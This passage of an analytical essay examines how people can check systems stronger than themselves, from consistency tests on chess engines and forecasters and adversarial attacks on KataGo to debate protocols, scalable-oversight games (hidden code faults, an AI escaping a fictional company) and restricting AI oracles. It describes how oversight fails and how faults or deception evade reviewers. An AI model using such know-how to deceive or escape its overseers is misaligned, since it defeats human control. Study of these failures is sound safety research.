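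Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover also wins if she can split her claim into solvable parts in a *stable* way, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly affect the truth of the whole. Without stability, the protocol rejects even a correct argument. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the paper's earlier definition of stability.

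Arguments about chess moves tend to be unstable. A winning move has to work against all of Black's replies, and there might be 35. If Bob lowers the probability of success against each reply from 1 to 34/35, one reply could always refute the move. An honest engine with a correct proof could therefore lose the debate. The protocol suits claims supported in several partly independent ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to reviewing a computer program with many tests, where no single test is decisive but together they make it likely that the program works.

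### Doing without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (July 2026) object that debate also requires two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, at least one of which must be truthful. Their paper, *How to Avoid Debate*, returns to a single prover and examines when the prover can convince a verifier of a result that depends on human judgement or a large database.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no method can do this for every calculation. If any single wrong answer changes the result, the verifier has to check all the answers and saves no work. Chen and colleagues therefore look at *robust* calculations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the answers is wrong. The verifier can then test a random sample. If 1 per cent of the answers are false, 300 random checks will find at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, whether there are ten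 thousand answers or ten billion. The rest of the protocol ensures that the prover has asked the right questions and used the answers correctly. In some versions, this guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

They also show that a single question is enough if the source of the answers is a polynomial of low degree, and one can convert any database into this form. Human judgement has no obvious equivalent, but Chen and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that a few wrong answers would not overturn a conclusion. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that fragile would not mean much. They suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

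Repeating questions removes random errors in the answers, but it cannot make a fragile claim robust. A chess move fails if one line in 42,875 refutes it, and careful judges will all agree about that line. Likewise, a plan that needs every step to succeed fails if one step does, and a verifier who samples the steps will probably miss that one.

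## Checking by consistency and by results

A verifier with neither a proof nor an honest adviser can still ask the engine several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. He can also ignore its reasons and count how often it wins. A beginner could do either, and both can expose faults in an engine far stronger than any human. The third premise, that no other kind of check gives as much assurance as an exhaustive one, is therefore true only if neither of these checks does.

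### What a contradiction shows

Suppose a forecaster gives a football team a 50 per cent chance of winning a tournament and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so we know before the tournament starts that at least one figure is wrong. But we can't tell from the contradiction which one it is. The team's chance of winning may be much lower than 50 per cent, or its chance of surviving the group stage may be much higher than 40 per cent.

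In chess, a contradiction between an engine's scores also gives a minimum size for the error. Suppose two positions must have the same value, but an engine scores them +0.7 and −0.1 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The scores are 0.8 apart, so at least one of them must be off by 0.4 or more.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested the chess program Leela in this way. They chose four rules that a novice can understand:

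- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after it.
- **Recommended moves.** The engine's score should hardly change after it plays the move it considers best.
- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black swap their pieces and the turn to move, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

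For the first three rules, they took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The last rule needs positions without pawns, which are rare in those games, so they generated 200,000 at random and compared each with seven rotated or reflected versions. The table shows how often Leela's scores differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
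|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most of the differences were small, and a slight change after a recommended move is normal because the outcome becomes clearer as the game goes on. Large contradictions occurred in only 0.09 per cent of the 200,000 positions, but that is still about 180 positions.

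In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, Leela put Black's chance at zero, because the move let White force mate. Here a verifier could find out which estimate was wrong by checking the mate.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. With eight times as many search steps per move, the share of recommended moves that changed the score by more than 0.05 fell from 19.5 to 6.5 per cent. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many severe failures when, instead of sampling positions at random, they used a program that repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the largest contradictions.

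Stockfish also broke all four rules. However, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, concluded that such tests are not yet an effective way to find its faults. They repeated an earlier study of Stockfish and found similar contradictions under the original conditions. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe those conditions as a search only ten plies deep. With deeper searches and positions from real games, Stockfish was much more consistent. Martin and colleagues report that beyond a certain depth the tests stop finding anything. A verifier can't tell from this whether the engine has stopped making mistakes or makes only mistakes the tests miss.

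### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Consistency tests are more useful where the right answer doesn't exist yet. Fluri and colleagues put 380 questions about future events, in 1,220 versions, to two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They checked four requirements:

- The probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 1.
- Rewording a question must not change the answer.
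- Some quantities can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre world record can't get slower between 2028 and 2036.
- For two events A and B, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A must equal the probability of B multiplied by the probability of A given B. This follows from *Bayes' rule*, because both products give the probability that A and B both happen.

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

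| Requirement | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One direction only | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Language models can give different answers to the same question, but this randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. GPT-4 did much better than the older model except on Bayes' rule, which requires four answers to be consistent with each other.

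Consistency would be a more valuable test if it predicted accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it does, applying ten checks to a range of models from 2024 on questions whose outcomes the researchers knew but the models did not. One of its two measures of inconsistency is the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the forecaster. For example, if a model gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, a gambler could sell it a ticket on each party, priced at 60 cents and paying $1 if that party wins. He would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

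They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate. For all ten checks together, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together. A check on conditional probabilities reached 0.92 on one set, but the check on an event and its opposite was useless on another, where the correlation was negative.

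Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that part of the correlation may arise because better models do better at everything. They also prepared 3,000 checks on questions that will resolve by 2028, so people can compare forecasters before the outcomes are known.

Simple consistency checks can be less informative for newer models, because a check that nearly every model passes doesn't separate good forecasters from bad ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most models on two simple checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. To find harder questions, *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) starts with 100 questions about conditional probabilities, picks the ten on which a model contradicts itself most, and has another model write new questions like them.

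### Consistent and wrong

A player's judgments can be consistent and still all be wrong. If the two sides swap pieces, Shannon's formula for counting pieces gives the same lead to the other side, and rotating a board without pawns doesn't change the result. The formula therefore always passes both consistency tests, although it judges many positions badly. For example, it puts Black ten points ahead in the drawn fortress where Black has two extra rooks, and White ten points ahead once the sides swap pieces.

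An engine could also pass these tests without judging positions any better, by turning every board to a standard orientation before scoring it. All eight versions would then get the same score, right or wrong. A dishonest engine could use the same trick to lie consistently about rotated boards, which would be hardly any harder than telling the truth. Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency tests might one day help to catch lies, but that hope assumes it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth.

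Equally strong engines can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues compared two versions of Stockfish, one with a neural network and one with an older, handwritten formula for judging positions. They adjusted the amount of search until each version scored about half the points in at least 1,000 games against Leela. The version with the neural network changed its evaluation by more than 0.25 after 5.1 per cent of its recommended moves, compared with 1.6 per cent for the older version. The older version needed about fifty times as many search steps to play equally well, and the extra search probably explains most of its consistency.

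Consistency and accuracy are more closely linked in language models that judge chess positions, but the match is not exact. When Hu and colleagues tested six models on boards without pawns rotated by 180 degrees, at most 10.6 per cent of 500 pairs of scores agreed to within three pawns, and the models often declared the rotated position illegal. In four other tests, the models ranked in the same order by consistency as by accuracy except at the top, where the most consistent model was not the most accurate.

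Forecasters can be consistent without knowing anything about the future. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question passes several of the checks used by Paleka and colleagues. The researchers also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

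Training can improve both consistency and accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could search the news. For each question, they generated related ones and trained a small language model to revise the answers together, using GPT-5.1's reasoning as well as its probabilities. This reduced three measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90 per cent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7 per cent. When they asked a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4 per cent worse.

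A verifier can therefore reject a pair of answers that contradict each other, but he can't accept an answer merely because it is consistent with the others. This means the third premise holds against consistency tests.

### Counting wins

A weak player who can't judge any of the moves in a game between two engines can still see which one won. If he has them play enough games, he can find out which is stronger, however far both are above his level.

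How many games he needs depends on the difference between the engines. If two equally strong engines play n games without draws, each will score 50 per cent on average. The *standard error*, which measures how much the score typically varies by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5 / √n.

For 400 games, this is 0.5 / 20 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A score of 55 per cent is two standard errors above an even result. Equally strong engines would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in only about 5 per cent of such matches.

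| Score of the stronger engine | Lead on the Elo scale | Games needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 10,000 |
| 55% | 35 | 400 |
| 60% | 70 | 100 |
| 75% | 191 | 16 |

These are the smallest useful matches. An engine that scores 55 per cent in the long run will score below that in about half of all 400-game matches, which leaves the verifier in doubt. With 1,600 games, it would pass the two-standard-error test about 98 per cent of the time.

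Draws reduce the variation in scores. If half the games are draws, about 200 games are enough to distinguish a 55 per cent score from an even one. But the strongest chess engines draw so often that the better one may score only slightly more than half the points, so the verifier may still need thousands of games.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues changed one rule in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The new version won 456 of 1,000 games against the old one, and they describe the two as about equally strong. If there were no draws, the standard error is about 16 games, so the result is 2.8 standard errors below half. The new version was therefore probably a little weaker, by about 31 Elo points.

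A match measures average strength but gives very little evidence about any given move. At 40 moves a game, an engine makes 4,000 moves in a 100-game match. To score 55 points instead of 50, it needs to turn only five losses into wins, which could take just five better moves. The other 3,995 might be no better than its opponent's, and some could be blunders that the opponent failed to punish.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

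The average also depends on the opponents. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could find out how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering it into positions where KataGo misjudges whether a large group of its own stones is safe. Human experts learned to use this method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

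Ordinary matches had not revealed this weakness. Testing KataGo against other leading programs would have been little use, because many of them have the same weakness and would not have exploited it. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no ranking from strongest to weakest fits all three results.

One might hope that the developers could simply train the weakness away. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

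1. KataGo's developers added examples of the weakness to its training games.
2. The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.
3. They built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type was to blame.

They then trained adversaries against the defended programs. The second column gives the number of search steps the defending program used for each move.

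| Defended program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added examples, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with added examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A separate adversary played KataGo after the nine rounds. It won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo used 512 search steps, which Tseng and colleagues consider superhuman, but only 4 per cent when KataGo used 4,096. Developing the adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on KataGo.

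A program needed little training to resist a fixed attack. In the nine-round defence, each new version of KataGo soon won over 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained on. A verifier who repeated only the old attack would have seen an excellent record just before a new adversary beat the same program. If he trains his own adversary and it fails, he learns that this much effort was not enough to find a weakness.

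A player who wants advice for games against ordinary opponents can still rely on KataGo's record, because those games resemble the ones in which KataGo earned its rating. He has much less reason to trust that record against an opponent who knows KataGo's weakness and chooses positions that exploit it.

### What a win says about one move

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where hardly any professional would have considered playing. Some expert commentators suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and experts later praised the move as brilliant and original.

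The win gave them little reason to change their minds. Suppose a commentator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the move is sound. He also expects AlphaGo to win 80 per cent of the time if it is sound and 70 per cent if it is a small mistake. After the win, the chance that the move was sound rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53 per cent.

AlphaGo's win shows that Lee didn't refute the move in that game, but he might have missed a better reply. The win would be even weaker evidence that the move was good if AlphaGo were much stronger, because it could make a small mistake and still almost always win.

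A loss is just as hard to interpret. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and Hu and colleagues recall that it lost the fourth game after Lee played an unexpected 78th move and AlphaGo then made an error. That loss doesn't show that AlphaGo's earlier moves in the game were bad, just as its win in the second game doesn't show that all its moves there were good.

Experts had better reasons for praising move 37 than the game's result. They could study how the stone affected the rest of the board, and they could later consult the estimates of stronger programs.

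To test the move by results, a verifier could have two engines play many games from the same position, half of them starting with move 37 and half with the move most professionals would have chosen. Because chance affects the results of both groups, he needs about 800 games with each move to detect a difference of five percentage points in win rate at two standard errors. Even then, he learns only which move works better for those two engines.

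*Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) applies a similar method to chess openings, using versions of Stockfish with limited strength. In one experiment, Stockfish played only 30 games under each of 60 conditions, so the standard error for one condition can be as high as nine percentage points. The engine had only ten milliseconds per move, so a faster computer would let it search further and could change the results. The study also checks the method on Connect Four, with 290 games for each of the seven first moves, whose true values are known.

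### When results are enough

Results can justify trusting a decision only if the verifier can repeat it and tolerate the failures. Chess engines meet both conditions, since they can play 400 games quickly and the stronger engine's 180 losses do no harm. A verifier who only wants to win most of his games can rely on a long record against similar opponents instead of checking any move exhaustively. The third premise holds for a claim about a particular move, but a claim about average performance needs no proof.

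Checking by results requires past cases that resemble the case that matters. KataGo's games against ordinary opponents no longer met this condition once someone had trained an adversary against it. The results also have to arrive in time to be useful. A forecaster's record on questions about next month may be weak evidence about its ten-year forecasts, and nobody can wait for a long series of ten-year forecasts to resolve.

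Rare failures take the most repetitions to detect. To be 95 per cent confident that a procedure fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a verifier needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. This is easy when each attempt is a fast game of chess, but he can't safely run the test if a single failure would be ruinous. And if he can make the decision only once, he will see the result too late to choose differently.

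## What follows for the oversight of AI systems

People who oversee AI systems have to decide whether to accept a proof, run code or carry out a plan. According to the fourth premise, the decisions that matter resemble the opening position of chess, where nobody can examine every continuation. But some of the work people now give to AI systems is much closer to a small endgame.

### Moves off the board

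Yudkowsky accepts the premise because he thinks most things in the world affect many others, which makes almost all real-world problems rich domains. Even chess is not a closed game when two people play it in a room. Arbital lists moves outside the rules, such as bribing or drugging the opponent, paying the referees, or switching the pieces while nobody is looking. A machine might use badly designed circuits as a radio to reach the internet. None of these moves appears in the game tree, so an exhaustive check of the tree would miss them.

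Arbital proposes a working rule that we should assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable, meaning that some of its possible strategies are ones we can't think of, unless its options are as simple as those of a program that only proves theorems. The figure is meant to give "almost all" a definite meaning and does not come from data. Arbital also mentions a possible exception to the general rule, which is that a pebble thrown on Earth slightly changes the pull of gravity on the Moon, but we have good reason to think that no AI could use this effect.

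The argument concerns everything a system might do, but an overseer often has to judge only its output. If a system claims that two numbers multiply to give N, the overseer can multiply them, whatever else the system could have done. The range of possible actions matters more when the output, such as a program on a company's servers or a business plan, affects the world in ways the overseer's check does not cover.

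### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, thinks that checking work is generally easier than producing it. If so, people can delegate work that they could not do themselves. For example, most people can tell whether a bottle leaks but could not make one. The alignment researcher Jan Leike applies the idea to code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs in a large program, but when a language model points out a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been.

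*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) takes the opposite view. Wentworth says that if he thoroughly researched an object in his house, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and chair may seem fine until the user's neck starts to hurt from holding his head at an awkward angle to see the screen. Buyers overlook such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same problem in alignment research that people delegate to AI.

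A reader who shares Christiano's view replied that this shows only that checking is hard. To show that checking is harder than producing, the reader said, Wentworth would have to argue that people could more easily build a better refrigerator than notice the faults in an existing one. Other readers objected that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who knows, for instance, how hard it is to tell whether a job applicant is any good.

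A refrigerator buyer benefits from a check that catches most faults, so both sides can be right about refrigerators. Wentworth's stronger argument is about systems that could kill us. He says that if our safety depends on even one property we can't check, we can't delegate the work. His examples include whether the system is deceiving us and whether its idea of "human" applies to new cases the way ours does. A chess proof has the same weakness, since one unexamined reply can refute the move.

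Another reader answered that people can detect some forms of deception and use what they learn to train the next system differently. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments before then. How much they learn depends on how closely those experiments resemble the critical try.

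Complexity theory does not settle the dispute. Solutions to problems in NP are easy to check by definition, but many problems are not in NP. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. An overseer can avoid this difficulty by rejecting every program they can't follow, though they will also reject some good ones.

In chess, the rules define a win, so the verifier at least knows what to check for. But many practical questions have no formal statement. Wentworth, for example, could not write a test for which refrigerator best serves his long-term values, however much computing power he had.

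Yudkowsky objects in *AGI Ruin* that an AI system's outputs take effect through a world that people only partly understand. He also doubts that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones. Alignment researchers have argued for years without agreeing, which lends this doubt some support, though better debaters might make more progress.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, made a related claim in 2025 about which tasks AI will master first. He argues that a task is easier to train AI on if it meets five conditions:

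- People agree on what a good solution is.
- They can check a solution in seconds.
- They can check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- They can rank solutions from better to worse.

A check of this kind can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size, a problem Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by repeatedly guessing and checking. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger at tasks that are easy to check.

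These views lead to different predictions:

| View | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | People helped by AI critics can check much of the work they delegate | Serious faults that remain hard to confirm after someone points them out |
| Wentworth | Work that passes inspection often has serious faults where nobody thought to look | Thorough studies of accepted work that find few such faults |
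| Yudkowsky | Oversight fails once a system has options its overseers have not thought of | Far stronger systems doing open-ended work for years without such failures |
| Wei | AI improves fastest where checks are quick and objective | Equally fast progress where no such check exists |

Wentworth agrees that people could test his view, but says it would be expensive because they would have to investigate many products in depth.

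### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

OpenAI's recent work in mathematics offers a partial test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to the roughly 90-year-old question of whether the smooth flow of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. An internal AI system had produced a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the system took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

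The check added about a fifth to the time, and the system did most of the extra work. Nobody could settle such a question by listing cases, but a proof removes the need to, as the binary test does in Nim. The overseer can let the computer check the steps and concentrate on whether the formal statement means what he thinks it means.

This last task is easy to get wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem probably stands, but the Lean check did not verify the argument in the paper and so is not a reason to trust it.

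A proof can also pass checking without being useful to its readers. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said that they believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. Their position was much like that of a grandmaster playing through a 200-move tablebase win.

On 6 October, OpenAI released many more results, which came from giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

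OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 manuscripts. Infobae's November article credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit.

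The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the total. This is not an error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 in a day and some of the revisions only clarified the text or updated a citation. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how far to trust an unchecked success.

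The manuscripts are slow to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory, and considered seven relevant. Only one of the thirty had a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

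Later in October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it, so other mathematicians could not check it.

Checking a proof does not check every claim made about it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. A machine-checked proof would not have exposed the mistake, because the false claim was that nobody had solved the problems before.

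The episode fits Wei's prediction best, since mathematics has agreed standards and, increasingly, automatic checks. The quick withdrawals support Christiano, because someone recognised the sign error soon after the model made it. But the mismatch between the Lean code and the paper is the kind of fault Wentworth expects, and many readers would not have looked there.

### Code that passes tests

Programmers can also write tests in advance. Wei points out that reading code for errors is tedious, while good tests can quickly check any number of solutions. A layperson can check that a website works by using it, although building it might take a team of engineers years.

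Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. If it fails on just one of them, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding the failure. Tests often catch accidental bugs because most of them affect many inputs, but someone who wants to hide a fault can make it occur on only one input.

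*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one language model added a hidden fault to a program and another had to detect it. The fault counted only if the program still passed its original tests and gave a wrong answer on an input the first model had chosen. The reviewing models caught many of the faults that the tests had missed. Even against the weakest reviewers, the strongest attackers did not succeed much more than half the time. However, the faults were often obvious to people, and real attacks can be spread over several files.

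A reviewer may also reject a bad program for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains expert-marked errors in medicine, science, mathematics, law and code, collected to test for this. Some of its examples are arguments with the correct conclusion that a program is wrong but an incorrect account of the error. A reviewer who accepts such an argument gets this case right but may well miss the error in the next program.

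A formal proof could cover every input to a program, as a Lean proof covers every case of a theorem. Wentworth objects that describing exactly what a program should do takes at least as much work as writing it, and that customers often don't know exactly what they want. This is less of a problem for a sorting function, which has a short, clear specification, than for software that must be secure in every way its owner cares about.

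### Plans and forecasts

Some proposals take much longer to check than to make. Wei's example is the advice to eat only bison and broccoli. Anyone can suggest it in seconds, but a study of its effects on health would take years. The same applies to a ten-year business plan or a forecast of the next decade.

A project's result may not show whose work was at fault. Wentworth imagines a project with 100 workers that succeeds only if every worker does his job properly. If it fails, a worker who built one small part can't tell whether he was to blame, and finding out would be a large and expensive project of its own. Repeating the project many times with different workers could narrow down the cause, but few large projects allow this.

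A plan also has to work despite other people's reactions. A verifier in chess can list Black's legal replies, but nobody can list everything a competitor or a government might do. Long-range plans are therefore more like chess openings than endgames, and in this respect they are even harder to check.

If Wei is right, AI should improve more slowly at making such plans, because training gets little feedback. The skill gap between the system and its overseer might then stay smaller where checking is hardest. But skills learned on checkable tasks could carry over to planning, so overseers can't rely on the gap staying smaller.

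### How success falls as the strength gap grows

When nobody can check work completely, the useful question is how often imperfect oversight succeeds. Engels and colleagues measured this in four games between a language model acting as overseer and one trying to defeat it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role and compared both with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, which they used as a measure of general strength.

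Besides the hidden-fault game, the models played three others. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a hidden killer. In the debate, the judge is the overseer. In the wargame, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. The table shows how the ratings changed as general strength increased, and the estimated chance that oversight succeeds against a system 400 points stronger.

| Game | Rating of the overseen side | Rating of the overseer | Success at a 400-point gap |
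|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | flat | rises | 51.7% |
| Mafia | rises | rises faster | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in code | rises | rises more slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargame | nearly flat | rises | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the debate result is less impressive than it looks. In the code game, stronger attackers did better mainly because they more often produced a working fault. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

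The 400-point figures are extrapolations, because the models in the study had ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points. The researchers assumed that the trends would continue in a straight line. They also told the models to act deceptively, and a system with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently. Most of the experiments took place between February and April 2025, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models.

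The study also shows that the trend should stop once players know a winning strategy. In a simple counting game, players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always reach 21 on his next turn, and by the same reasoning, the earlier totals to aim for are 1, 6 and 11. Once the models had found this strategy, greater general strength made no difference. Likewise, a larger strength gap does not hurt an overseer who can check every move.

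People might oversee a much stronger model in steps, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then using that one to oversee the next. Readers sympathetic to Christiano similarly argue that people who have aligned a system twice as smart as themselves should use it to help align one four times as smart.

Every step has to succeed, so more steps also mean more chances to fail. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general strength. Let G be the total gap, n the number of equal steps, and a the overseer's advantage when both sides have the same general strength. The chance that all the steps succeed is

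[1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400)]^(−n).

The table applies this formula to a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

Dividing oversight into several small steps helps only if the task favours the overseer when both sides are equally strong. Otherwise, a single step is best, though it will almost certainly fail. In the code game, two steps worked best for a middle range of gaps in strength and one step worked best for larger gaps, because attackers gained more from extra strength than reviewers did.

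The model treats each step as independent, but an AI system that is secretly untrustworthy could damage every later step. Even if the steps are independent, small risks accumulate. If oversight has a 10 per cent chance of failing permanently with each new generation of systems, the chance of having avoided failure falls below half after seven generations.

### Restricting the options

An overseer who can't check everything a system might do could limit the system's options. Arbital describes a proposal to restrict an oracle's options so severely that its domain is no longer rich, and to proceed only if the overseers know this well enough. The central example is an oracle that only proves theorems from the standard axioms of set theory.

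Suppose a simple program checks each proof an AI oracle provides and tells people only whether it passed. Twenty questions then have 2^20, or about a million, possible sets of answers. If the program is sound, the oracle can't get a false theorem passed. It could still withhold a proof, so people learn little when no proof arrives.

This safety would make the oracle much less useful. People could ask only questions they can state formally, which rules out most questions about business, policy or machines such as refrigerators. They would also have to leave the proofs unread, and so would miss any new ideas in them. Reading the proofs would give the oracle hundreds of pages in which to influence people, instead of one yes-or-no answer.

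Milder restrictions take away fewer useful options. Many websites let users format their comments with a few simple symbols but do not accept arbitrary web code. This makes it much easier for the site's owner to check comments for harmful code, and most users hardly miss the extra options. An AI system could work under similar limits, for example by writing programs in a language that has no command for using the network.

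The overseer still has to know that the restriction holds. He can try to break it, but failed attempts cover only the methods he tried, much as a defence against one Go adversary may fail against the next. He can also prove that the software allows no other actions, but the proof applies to a model of the computer, which might leave out a circuit that can act as a radio, so he has to check the physical system too. A good restriction leaves him less to check by removing most of the routes to harm, but only the simplest restrictions can be verified with close to the certainty of an endgame table.

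### Which work people can delegate, and when

Forecasts of AI progress usually estimate when a system will be able to do a task. Safe delegation also depends on when people will be able to check the result, and the two dates can be far apart. OpenAI's model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation for an average result, while experts may need months or years to review a major one. As systems produce more, the share of their work that anyone has checked could fall.

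Benchmarks can hide this difference. Wei observes that almost all popular benchmarks of the past decade have objective answers that people can check quickly and in large numbers. A system's progress on them is good evidence about similar work, but weak evidence that people can safely give it work that lacks such checks.

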